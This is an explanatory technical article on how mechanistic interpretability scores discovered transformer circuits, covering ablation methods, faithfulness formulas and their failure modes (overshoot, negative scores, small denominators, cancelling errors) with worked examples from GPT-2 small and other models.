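# Faithfulness, completeness and minimality: how discovered circuits are scored

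## What a circuit is and how it is run on its own

A circuit is a small part of a neural network's computation that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. The term is used in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow. A language model has too many parts to study all at once, so researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and look for the few parts that produce it.

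The three usual criteria for judging a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A circuit is faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model does. It is complete if it contains every part the model uses for the task. It is minimal if it contains no part that is irrelevant to the task. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still applies all three, and some of its models are more than twenty times the size of the one Wang and colleagues studied.

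### The model as a graph

The models in question are transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model keeps a vector of numbers for each token. Every layer holds two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small feed-forward networks) transform the information at each position separately. Neither kind overwrites the vector. Each component reads it and adds its own output, so that after layer l the vector at a given position is

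h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the combined output of the layer's attention heads and f(l) is the output of its MLP. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the total into one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Leaving normalization aside, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) is the usual reference for this view, which turns the model into a computation graph. The nodes are the heads and MLPs, together with the input and the final logits. An edge carries one node's output to another node's input. A head in layer 2 has a direct edge to a head in layer 9 because its output is still part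 of the sum that layer 9 receives.

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that most circuit research has used, has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports that it has 32,491 edges. You get that total if you count each head as three receivers, one each for its query, key and value. The query and key together determine which positions the head reads from, the value determines what it takes from them, and different edges can matter for each.

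A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that connects the input to the logits, and its complement is everything else in the model. Researchers choose how fine-grained the graph is. Wang and colleagues treated the same head at two token positions as two nodes, while other work goes down to single neurons. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call "circuit" an operational term because what a search finds depends on how one defines the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness. That seems right, so a claim to have found "the" circuit for a task is not very informative until those three choices are stated.

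### Prompts and task metrics

The standard example is indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that is not the subject of the last clause. Small models can do this. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, reports an accuracy of 92% for GPT-2 small and 99% for Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but only 71% for the much larger Llama-3.1 8B.

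A circuit experiment needs pairs of prompts. The clean input elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted input is a near-copy in which the right answer differs or disappears. For IOI, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "John" and "Mary" about equally likely. Wang and colleagues instead fill the sentence with three unrelated names. Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of corruption partly defines the task. If the corruption swaps a name for a random one, the circuit has to account for why the model prefers the right name to a random name, rather than why it produces the right name at all.

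The experiment also needs a task metric, a number for how strongly the behaviour shows. Three are common.

The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 IOI prompts. Softmax turns a difference of logits into a ratio of probabilities, so on a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times (e^3.56) as probable as "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that only makes names in general more likely.

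The probability difference does the same with probabilities and suits tasks with many right answers. For "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", Hanna and colleagues add up the probabilities of all endings from 42 to 99 and subtract those of 00 to 41. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) note in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that probabilities can fail to reveal components that push against the correct answer.

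Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distributions of the full model and the circuit. If the full model gives token t the probability P(t) and the circuit gives it Q(t), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(t) · log(P(t)/Q(t)). It is zero when the two distributions agree exactly and positive otherwise. It requires no list of right answers, and it detects changes that the logit difference ignores. Those changes can be large, because GPT-2 small puts only 49% of its probability on the correct name in IOI and the rest on other tokens. It is debatable whether a circuit for picking names should reproduce the rest.

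### Running the circuit alone

To run a circuit on its own, researchers run the whole model but replace the activation on every edge outside the circuit with one that lacks the information the task needs. This replacement is called ablation, though Wang and colleagues call it "knockout".

In the most common version, the researcher first runs the model on the corrupted input and stores the output z'_u of every node u. The model then receives the clean input. At each node v, the researcher assembles the input from two sources:

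input to v = Σ [ i_e · z_u + (1 − i_e) · z'_u ]

The sum runs over all edges e from an earlier node u into v, and i_e is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 otherwise. At the end, we compare the task metric with that of the unmodified model.

The formula gives the expected result at both extremes. If every edge is in the circuit, the second term is zero, each node receives its ordinary input, and the model runs as it normally would on the clean prompt. If no edge is in the circuit, every node receives the input it would have received on the corrupted prompt, so the output is exactly that of the corrupted prompt, even though the model was given the clean one.

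The term z_u is the output of node u during the current, partly ablated run, which generally differs from its output in a normal clean run. If u is in the circuit but some of its incoming edges are not, u receives a mixture of clean and corrupted inputs, and this affects the output it sends to later nodes. If none of u's incoming edges are in the circuit, its input is entirely corrupted, so z_u equals z'_u and including its outgoing edges in the circuit changes nothing. Hanna and colleagues therefore prune such nodes, along with nodes that have no outgoing edges in the circuit.

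*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used this test, and recent work such as *MechRL* (2026) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) runs circuits the same way. The test is demanding because most of the model is corrupted. Hanna and colleagues look for circuits with 1–2% of the model's edges, so at least 98% of the edges carry corrupted values.

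### What replaces an activation, and where

The formula above uses resampling ablation, which replaces a component's activation with the value it takes on another input. The two main alternatives are zero ablation and mean ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. This is simple, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, which removes whatever varies across those prompts and keeps whatever they share.

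The choice of reference prompts therefore matters. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the signal that a name has been repeated, which the model needs to solve the task. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar intact.

A mean can still be a value the component never produces. Rai and colleagues give the example of activations that lie on a circle and average to its centre. Resampling avoids this because it uses values the component produces on some input, but the combination of clean and corrupted values may never occur when the model runs normally.

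The researcher must also decide how narrowly to ablate. Node ablation replaces a component's output for every later component that reads it. Edge ablation replaces the output for only one of those later components and leaves the current value in place for the rest. Defining a circuit as a list of edges is a more specific claim than defining it as a list of heads, because a list of heads keeps all of their outgoing edges. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that such choices can substantially change a circuit's score.

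Wang and colleagues used node ablation with means, and they ablated only attention heads. The MLPs kept running normally in every test, which limits the claim to a circuit that performs IOI with the help of intact MLPs. Removing all the MLPs after the first layer lowers the logit difference to −1.1, meaning the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

### The IOI circuit

The circuit has 26 heads, which account for 1.1% of the model's pairs of head and token position. It finds the names in the sentence, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. The table gives each head as layer.head, counting from zero.

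| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about each token to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repetition by way of the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name (S is the subject) |
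| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Read the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Read the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The name movers are the best understood. On average, they place 59% of their attention on the correct name. To check that they copy the names they attend to, Wang and colleagues computed what each head would output if it attended perfectly to a name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

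The negative name movers do the reverse, and so make the model worse at the task. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the model's prediction, which would limit the loss during training when its first choice is wrong. A circuit that leaves them out can score higher on IOI than the full model.

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find backup name movers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had taken over. They kept the eight with the strongest effect after the ablation, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and the rest read and write the names in various other ways. It is unclear why a model would have such backups. One guess is that they result from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network and so rewards redundancy.

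### How methods find circuits, and why the result needs a score

Wang and colleagues traced their circuit largely by hand, but automatic methods score the edges. Activation patching replaces one edge's activation with its corrupted value, runs the model, records how much the metric changes, and repeats this for every edge. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) works backwards from the output and drops each edge whose removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) presents edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates every edge's effect at once from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Hanna and colleagues' EAP-IG averages the gradient over several blends of the clean and corrupted inputs, because the gradient at a single point can be near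 zero even for an edge that matters.

ACDC yields a circuit directly. With the other methods, the researcher keeps the edges that score above a threshold, keeps the n highest-scoring edges, or builds the circuit by greedy search. These methods remain the standard tools. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) include ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG in *CircuitKIT*, a software library for circuit analysis, and recommend EAP-IG as the default.

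None of this guarantees that the circuit works. Ranking edges produces a top hundred for any task, even one the model cannot do. Each score also describes a single edge, while the circuit has to function with all the other edges ablated together. Hanna and colleagues argue that a circuit must be faithful to justify studying it in place of the model, because an explanation that fits an unfaithful circuit may be wrong about the model. When they used EAP to select circuits of 100 and 200 edges for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, so many of the selected heads had no incoming edge that pruning left both circuits empty.

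## How faithfulness is computed and normalized

A faithfulness score compares the circuit, run with everything outside it ablated, to the full model. Several formulas are in use, and they can give the same circuit different scores. Below, M is the full model, C is the circuit, and F(C) is the task metric averaged over a set of prompts when only the circuit runs normally. Later papers write m instead of F.

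### The gap and the plain ratio

Wang and colleagues took the absolute difference between the two averages:

|F(M) − F(C)|

A gap of 0 means the circuit matches the model on average, and the gap has no upper limit. The IOI circuit has a gap of 0.46. The full model's logit difference is 3.56, so the circuit reaches 3.10, or 87% of the model's performance.

The gap is hard to compare across tasks because it is in the units of the metric. Hanna and colleagues also test gender bias, using prompts like "The nurse said that" and measuring the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". GPT-2 small averages only 0.88 on this metric, so a gap of 0.46 would be more than half of the behaviour. The absolute value also discards the direction of the error, so a circuit with a logit difference of 4.02 gets the same 0.46 as one with 3.10.

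Dividing instead of subtracting removes the units:

F(C) / F(M)

Here a score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the full model, and 0 means that the circuit's metric is zero. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used this ratio with accuracy as F. The task is to name the contents of one of seven boxes, given a list of which object is in which box. In Llama-7B, a circuit of 72 attention heads and the full model both get 66% of 500 prompts right, for a score of 1.00. In Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic, the same circuit gets 73% right and the full model gets 82%, for a score of 0.89.

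The weakness of the plain ratio is that a model without the relevant information may not score zero. Chance accuracy on the box task is 14%, so a circuit that named one of the seven objects at random would score 0.14/0.66, or 0.21. This hardly matters for Prakash and colleagues' results, because their circuits of randomly chosen heads got almost nothing right. It matters more for logit differences, which can be far below zero when the model is ablated.

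### Two baselines

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, subtract the ablated model's performance from both parts of the ratio:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The symbol ∅ stands for the empty circuit, which is the model with everything ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means its metric equals the full model's. A score in between is the fraction of the gap between those two models' metrics that the circuit recovers.

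Marks and colleagues build circuits from features, which are directions in the model's activations that a separately trained network (a sparse autoencoder) picks out as interpretable. They use mean ablation, so m(∅) is the model's performance when it has information about the task but not about the particular sentence. One of their circuits handles subject–verb agreement across a relative clause in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. It has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. They kept it small enough to annotate every node by hand, so their detailed account of the mechanism covers about a fifth of the model's performance above the baseline.

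Hanna and colleagues write the score as (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's metric, and b and b′ are the full model's metric on the clean and corrupted prompts. Under resampling, the empty circuit gives exactly the output of the corrupted prompt, so this is the same formula with a different ablation. Mueller and colleagues chose the two-baseline score over Wang and colleagues' difference for their benchmark because it gives 0 and 1 a fixed meaning.

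The second baseline matters more when the corrupted prompt makes the model favour a different answer than when it favours neither. For IOI, GPT-2 small has a logit difference of 3.80 on Hanna and colleagues' clean prompts and 0.03 on the corrupted ones, which favour neither name. In their Capital–Country task, the clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of" and the corrupted one names another capital, such as Brasilia. The metric is the logit of "Albania" minus the logit of "Brazil". It is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, because the corrupted prompt makes the model favour Brazil.

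Now suppose that a circuit ends up with a logit difference of exactly 0 on each task:

IOI: (0 − 0.03) / (3.80 − 0.03) = −0.01

Capital–Country: (0 + 6.72) / (6.12 + 6.72) = 0.52

The plain ratio is 0 in both cases, even though the circuits have different effects. With everything ablated, the logit difference is 6.72 in favour of Brazil, and the Capital–Country circuit brings it to 0. The IOI circuit has no effect and leaves the logit difference between the names at 0, where it was in the ablated model.

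The normalized score also doesn't show whether a circuit does the task. A circuit that scores 0.52 on Capital–Country still gives Albania and Brazil equal probability, so it fails the task. The table applies the same arithmetic to four of Hanna and colleagues' tasks and gives the metric value a circuit needs to score 0.85, the level they aimed for. The Greater-Than task is to complete a range of years, and its metric is a difference of probabilities.

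| Task | Clean | Corrupted | Score of a circuit whose metric is 0 | Metric needed for a score of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3.80 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 3.23 |
| Greater-Than | 0.81 | −0.46 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| Capital–Country | 6.12 | −6.72 | 0.52 | 4.19 |
| Gender bias | 0.88 | −3.22 | 0.79 | 0.27 |

Gender bias is the extreme case because its corrupted prompts replace "nurse" with "man", which pushes the model towards "he" much more strongly than "nurse" pushes it towards "she". As a result, a circuit with no gender preference scores 0.79, and one with less than a third of the model's bias can pass 0.85. A normalized score is hard to interpret without the two baselines, so papers should report them, as Hanna and colleagues do.

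### Averaging over prompts

With more than one prompt, one can either average the metric over all prompts and then compute the ratio, or compute a ratio for each prompt and average the ratios. Suppose the full model is 1 logit above the baseline on one prompt and 5 above it on another, and the circuit is 1 and 2.5 above it. The ratio of the averages is 3.5/6, or 0.58. The average of the ratios is (1 + 0.5)/2, or 0.75.

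The ratio of averages gives more weight to prompts on which the model shows the behaviour strongly. The average of ratios weights every prompt equally, even when the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can become very large. Wang and colleagues' 87% is a ratio of averages, and Miller and colleagues found that this method gives the IOI circuit a lower score than the average of ratios does.

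*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues for the ratio of averages because it matches how the search works. Discovery methods average each edge's score over all prompts, so they look for the circuit that accounts for the summed behaviour, and it makes sense to grade the circuit on that behaviour. This seems right for evaluating the method, but the ratios for individual prompts are more relevant to whether the circuit explains what the model does on a given sentence.

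Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, do average the ratios. They study whether a model continues "The bridge was inspected by the" with a living agent and "The bridge was flooded by the" with an inanimate cause. The metric is the mean logit of several hundred animate nouns minus that of several hundred inanimate ones. They keep only prompt pairs for which the full model's clean and corrupted metrics have opposite signs and differ by more than 0.5. That difference is the denominator of the score, so the filter also keeps the ratios from becoming very large.

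### Scores that need no ratio

KL divergence needs no baseline, because it is already 0 for a perfect match. Researchers usually average it over the prompts. Conmy and colleagues recommend it over the logit difference for steering a search, partly because a subgraph's logit difference can overshoot the model's. In one run of an early version of ACDC, the logit difference of the shrinking subgraph ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the reference value was about 3.55. If the aim is to match the model and the subgraph has overshot it, removing a useful component counts as an improvement, so what the search keeps depends on the order in which it tries the edges. KL divergence cannot overshoot, since any departure from the model's output makes it positive. Conmy and colleagues call it the least flawed metric they tried, although it worked less well on one of their tasks, completing the documentation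 of a Python function.

*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) calls this kind of match "output faithfulness" and adds a check on individual edges. The researchers delete each circuit edge once from the full model and once from the circuit, and each time they measure the KL divergence from the intact model. If the circuit approximates the model well, the edges that matter in one should matter in the other. On four tasks, the two divergences rose together almost linearly. A few edges affected the circuit but not the full model, so any finding about a single edge is worth checking on the full model.

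Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that KL divergence over the whole vocabulary penalizes a circuit for changes unrelated to the task, and that a few outliers can dominate an average of raw logit differences. They propose using task accuracy instead, which they call functional faithfulness. An IOI circuit that they found with ACDC has an accuracy of 51.6%, about what guessing between the two names would give. Their own method, DiscoGP, uses gradient descent to learn which weights and edges to keep, and its circuit has an accuracy of 100%.

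The comparison puts ACDC at a disadvantage. Yu and colleagues set everything outside the circuit to zero, whereas ACDC normally selects edges that suffice when the rest of the model carries corrupted values. The 51.6% shows that the circuit does not work in isolation from the rest of the network, but working in isolation is a stricter requirement than the one ACDC is designed to meet.

Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If a circuit put "Mary" ahead by 0.1 logits on every prompt, its accuracy would be 100%, even though it kept only 3% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. Punzo and colleagues' circuit in the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 has a faithfulness of 85% and an accuracy of 97%. It nearly always gives the right answer a higher logit than the wrong one, but by a smaller margin than the full model does.

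Faithfulness can also be measured by how often the circuit gives the same answer as the model, right or wrong. Yu and colleagues train DiscoGP for this agreement, using as the loss the negative log-probability that the circuit assigns to the full model's top answer, but they then report accuracy on the task. Agreement and accuracy hardly differ for GPT-2 small on IOI, because the model prefers the correct name on 99.3% of prompts. They can differ more for a model that makes more mistakes. Llama-3.1 8B gets 71% of IOI prompts right, so a perfect copy of it would have only 71% accuracy, and a circuit that solved every prompt would agree with it on only 71% of them.

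### Doing the task or copying the model

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help the model do the task. The other is to find every component that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. Many studies mix the two, for example by searching for all influential components and then treating a higher score as better.

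The ambiguity goes back to Wang and colleagues. They define a faithful circuit as one that performs the task as well as the model does, but their formula also penalizes a circuit for performing better. For example, leaving out the negative name movers helps a circuit do IOI but makes it a worse copy of GPT-2 small.

Accuracy, the circuit's raw metric, and a normalized score read as "higher is better" are suitable for measuring how well a circuit performs the task. To measure how closely it matches the full model, suitable scores are the absolute gap between the two, KL divergence, agreement with the model's answers, or the distance of the normalized score from 1. The two-baseline formula can serve either purpose, so a paper that uses it has to state whether a better score is a higher one or one closer to 1. Mueller and colleagues defined separate summary scores for their benchmark, CPR for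 performance and CMD for the match.

The choice affects the search as well as the grading. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute size of their effect to keep the harmful ones. They note that ranking by signed effect would produce circuits that perform better but omit part of the mechanism. Prakash and colleagues keep only heads that contribute positively. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with the logit difference as its target, it found none of the negative heads. With KL divergence it recovered them, but only at very small thresholds, where the search keeps many more edges.

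A score near 1 can even be a sign that a circuit is missing important components. Hanna and colleagues tested a task in which GPT-2 small must name a category, such as "gems" after "diamonds, and other". An EAP-IG circuit of 2,000 edges, selected with KL divergence, reached full faithfulness, which no circuit based on exact activation patching did. The researchers suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have scored this high because it left out important heads that work against the right answer.

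A circuit that omits one helpful head and one harmful head of equal strength can still match the model's logit difference and score exactly 1. KL divergence makes such a coincidence less likely, because the whole distribution would have to match.

### What work from 2026 uses

The two-baseline ratio is now the usual choice. Punzo and colleagues use it with Hanna and colleagues' threshold of 85%. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* also defines faithfulness as a ratio of clean-minus-corrupted differences. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) divides by the effect of patching all candidate components at once, and a score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the intact model's average result.

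Seth and colleagues implement two versions of the ratio in CircuitKIT. One gives the complement its corrupted activations, and the other replaces them with zeros or means. The library keeps the sign of the score unless the user chooses to clip it to between 0 and 1, and it marks the result as invalid when the clean and corrupted baselines are nearly equal or in the wrong order. Both versions subtract the metric on the corrupted prompt, so an empty circuit won't necessarily score 0 when the complement is replaced with zeros or means. Marks and colleagues avoid this by computing the baseline with the same kind of ablation they use to evaluate the circuit.

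*MechRL*, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to prune edges, instead normalizes the KL divergence between circuit and model into a faithfulness score. This score measures how closely the circuit matches the model's outputs, so a circuit does not score higher for outperforming the model.

A score's name is not a reliable guide to what it measures. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare discovery methods by a "recovery score" based on the task metric. They corrupt the circuit's own components, leave the rest of the model clean, and measure how quickly the metric departs from its clean value. This tests whether the circuit is necessary, although the score's name suggests normalized faithfulness. A circuit can do well on this test without being able to perform the task alone.

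## Where normalized faithfulness misleads

The normalized score is easy to interpret between 0 and 1, but the formula allows values outside that range. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) reports 817 scores for circuits containing 5% of a model's edges, and 125 of them are below 0 or above 1, with extremes of −0.85 and 2.49. Some of these values reflect what the circuit does, while others come from dividing by a number close to zero. Even a score of exactly 1 can mislead, because errors on different prompts can cancel.

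### Overshoot

A score above 1 usually means that the circuit leaves out components that work against the behaviour. Suppose the helpful components add 5 to the logit difference, the harmful ones subtract 3, and the ablated model is at 0. The full model then reaches 2. A circuit with all the helpful components and none of the harmful ones scores 5/2, or 2.5. A circuit with only half of the helpful effect and none of the harmful effect still scores 1.25. The score can therefore be far above 1 when the helpful and harmful effects are both large and nearly cancel.

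This is likely to happen with ambiguous sentences. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied garden path sentences, which suggest one grammatical structure but turn out to have another. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma, if the politician signed the bill, or with "was", if "the bill" begins a new clause. The metric is the difference between the logits of the comma and "was", and the circuits consist of sparse autoencoder features.

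For this construction, the circuit in Pythia-70m has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48. For a second construction ("The guitarist knew the song"), the circuit has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. The corresponding circuits in the larger Gemma-2-2b score 0.23 and 0.07. The circuit that scores 3.48 is the furthest of the four from matching its model, but it would rank first if higher scores were treated as better.

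Hanna and Mueller think the circuit that scored 3.48 probably lacks many of the features that favour the garden path reading. They selected features by the absolute size of their effect, so these features could qualify, but many may have fallen below the threshold. When they lowered the threshold, the score moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to annotate by hand.

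They therefore don't claim to have described the whole mechanism. Their evidence for the features they annotated comes from a separate experiment, in which they set groups of features to high or zero values and reversed Pythia's preferred reading. That result doesn't depend on the circuit's faithfulness.

Overshoot also raises any summary that adds up scores across circuit sizes, such as the area under the faithfulness curve.

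### Negative scores

A negative score means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, so giving the circuit its clean activations moved the metric in the wrong direction.

Rai and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for sequence completion, the task of continuing a repeating list of names. It scores 0.60 on that task and −0.47 on IOI. With the IOI baselines that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov measured (3.80 and 0.03), −0.47 would correspond to a logit difference of about −1.7, so the circuit would favour "John" over "Mary". This may be because components for continuing repeated text promote the name that has already occurred twice.

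Some circuits have negative scores even on the task they were meant to explain. The table below gives the scores of GPT-2 small circuits found with EAP for three variants of IOI, each tested on held-out prompts of the same variant, along with the scores of EAP-IG circuits of the same size.

| IOI variant | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name comes first | −0.12 | 0.59 |
| Passive sentence | −0.52 | 0.52 |
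| Three names | −0.85 | 0.56 |

Both columns use the same prompts and formula, so the negative scores suggest a problem with how EAP ranks edges. Rai and colleagues warn against using differences between such circuits as evidence about mechanisms, because the circuits do not explain even the data they were discovered on.

Negative scores can also matter in practice. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct uses to refuse harmful requests. When they kept the circuit and set everything else to zero, it scored −2.61, which means its tendency to refuse harmful requests was lower than the full model's tendency to refuse harmless ones. Someone planning to prune the model down to this circuit would want to know that, and could not have learned it from a score of 0.

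### A small or inverted denominator

The normalized score can be rewritten as

1 − (F(M) − F(C)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

where F(∅) is the metric for the fully ablated model. The numerator is the circuit's shortfall, and the denominator is the gap between the two baselines. The same shortfall therefore costs more when the gap is smaller. In the example below, the circuit is always 0.5 logits short of the full model, and only the ablated model's metric changes.

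| Full model | Ablated model | Circuit | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5.0 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 0.1 | −4 |
| 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.5 | −0.1 | 6 |

In the last row, the ablated model does slightly better than the full one, so the gap is inverted. The circuit does worse than both, yet its score looks like an extreme overshoot.

Rai and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct which of two objects is in a box of a given colour. The model was right on only 57% of the prompts, not far above chance, and the gap between the average metrics of the full and ablated models was close to zero. A circuit discovered on a version with lettered boxes scored 2.49 on these prompts, while the circuit discovered on the coloured boxes scored 0.57.

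To test how reliable such numbers are, the researchers repeatedly drew two random resamples of the 200 test prompts and compared the circuit's score on each. They defined the noise floor as the 95th percentile of the differences. The median floor was 0.056 for the variants they kept. The floor for the coloured boxes was about 1.22, larger than any realistic difference between two circuits, so they excluded that comparison.

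The problem is worse for single prompts, where there is no average to steady the gap. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, look for the circuit behind a model's answer to one particular question. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and used the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the three wrong ones as the metric. Three marketing questions gave these results:

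| Question | Full model | Corrupted prompt | Circuit | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

On question 1, the gap is only 0.12, so a moderate error produces a score above 2. On question 2, the model does better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one, and a circuit that does worse than the model did on either prompt scores 1.32. On question 3, the model still favours the right option after the corruption. Wu and Barez attribute this to causes such as a bias towards options in certain positions. The negative score here is still informative, because the circuit does favour the wrong options. The formula was designed for tasks like IOI, where researchers write the prompts so that the corruption reliably removes the answer. It is much less dependable on questions that weren't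 written that way.

### Errors that cancel

Averaging steadies the denominator but lets errors cancel. Suppose a circuit has the same effect on two prompts, while the full model shows the behaviour more strongly on the second:

| | Full model above baseline | Circuit above baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| Prompt 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |

The ratio of the averages is 8/8, a perfect 1, even though the circuit is off by 2 on both prompts and misses whatever makes the model respond to them differently. The average of the ratios is 1.33, which shows that something is wrong. But that average can also hide errors. If the circuit were 3 above the baseline on both prompts, the ratios would be 1.5 and 0.5 and their average exactly 1, while the ratio of the averages would be 0.75.

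Hanna and Mueller averaged ratios, and their dataset has only 24 sentences per construction. A few sentences with small gaps, and therefore very large ratios, may have contributed to the 3.48, along with the missing features.

### What each repair discards

The simplest fix is to clip the score, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. This makes tables tidier and keeps extreme values out of averages. But it also makes a circuit that scores 3.48 look perfect, and a circuit that favours the wrong answer look like one that does nothing. For example, an IOI circuit that Seth and colleagues found in Llama-3.2-1B has a logit difference of −0.57 in isolation, compared with 1.69 for the full model, so it favours the wrong name. Clipping would change its score from −0.35 to 0. Rai and colleagues decided against clipping because it would have misrepresented about an eighth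 of their data.

Another option is the absolute deviation from 1, |1 − score|, which treats overshoot as an error. It discards the direction of the error, so 0.8 and 1.2 both become 0.2. It also has no upper limit, and a small performance gap between the full and ablated models inflates it just as much as it inflates the original score.

Wu and Barez propose normalized deviation faithfulness (NDF), which puts a limit on that deviation. For a question q, its corrupted version q′, the model M, the circuit C and the metric L, the formula is

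NDF = 1 − min( |(L(M(q)) − L(C(q))) / (L(M(q)) − L(M(q′)))|, 1 )

The fraction is the circuit's error as a share of the gap. NDF is 1 if there is no error and 0 if the error is at least as large as the gap. For a normalized score s, NDF is 1 − min(|1 − s|, 1), so it falls linearly from 1 to 0 as s moves from 1 to either 0 or 2. The table applies each conversion to four scores reported above or in the same papers. The score of 1.25 is for a circuit that Rai and colleagues found in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by mixing prompts from two tasks.

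| Normalized score | Clipped | Absolute deviation | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.47 | 0 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3.48 | 1 | 2.48 | 0 |

NDF bounds the score for each question, so one bad denominator can't dominate the average. It also counts every error against the circuit, so errors on different questions can't cancel. On the three marketing questions, the NDF scores are 0.00, 0.68 and 0.00.

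However, it gives the same score, 0, to a circuit that does nothing, one that doubles the effect and one that reverses it. The small denominator also remains a problem. With a gap of 0.1, an error of 0.05 halves the score, although the same error would hardly matter on a question with a much larger gap. The absolute value also removes the sign of the gap, so the 0.68 on question 2 looks like a fairly good result and doesn't show that the corruption had improved the model's answer.

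Wu and Barez's main result is that, on MMLU, circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges had an average NDF of about 0.6, which they describe as recovering roughly 60% of the model's performance. An NDF of 0.6 can equally mean that a circuit is at 140% of the model's performance. They also built ten circuits per question, one from the question itself and nine from paraphrases, and kept the one with the highest score on that question, so some of the selected circuits may have matched the model's performance by luck.

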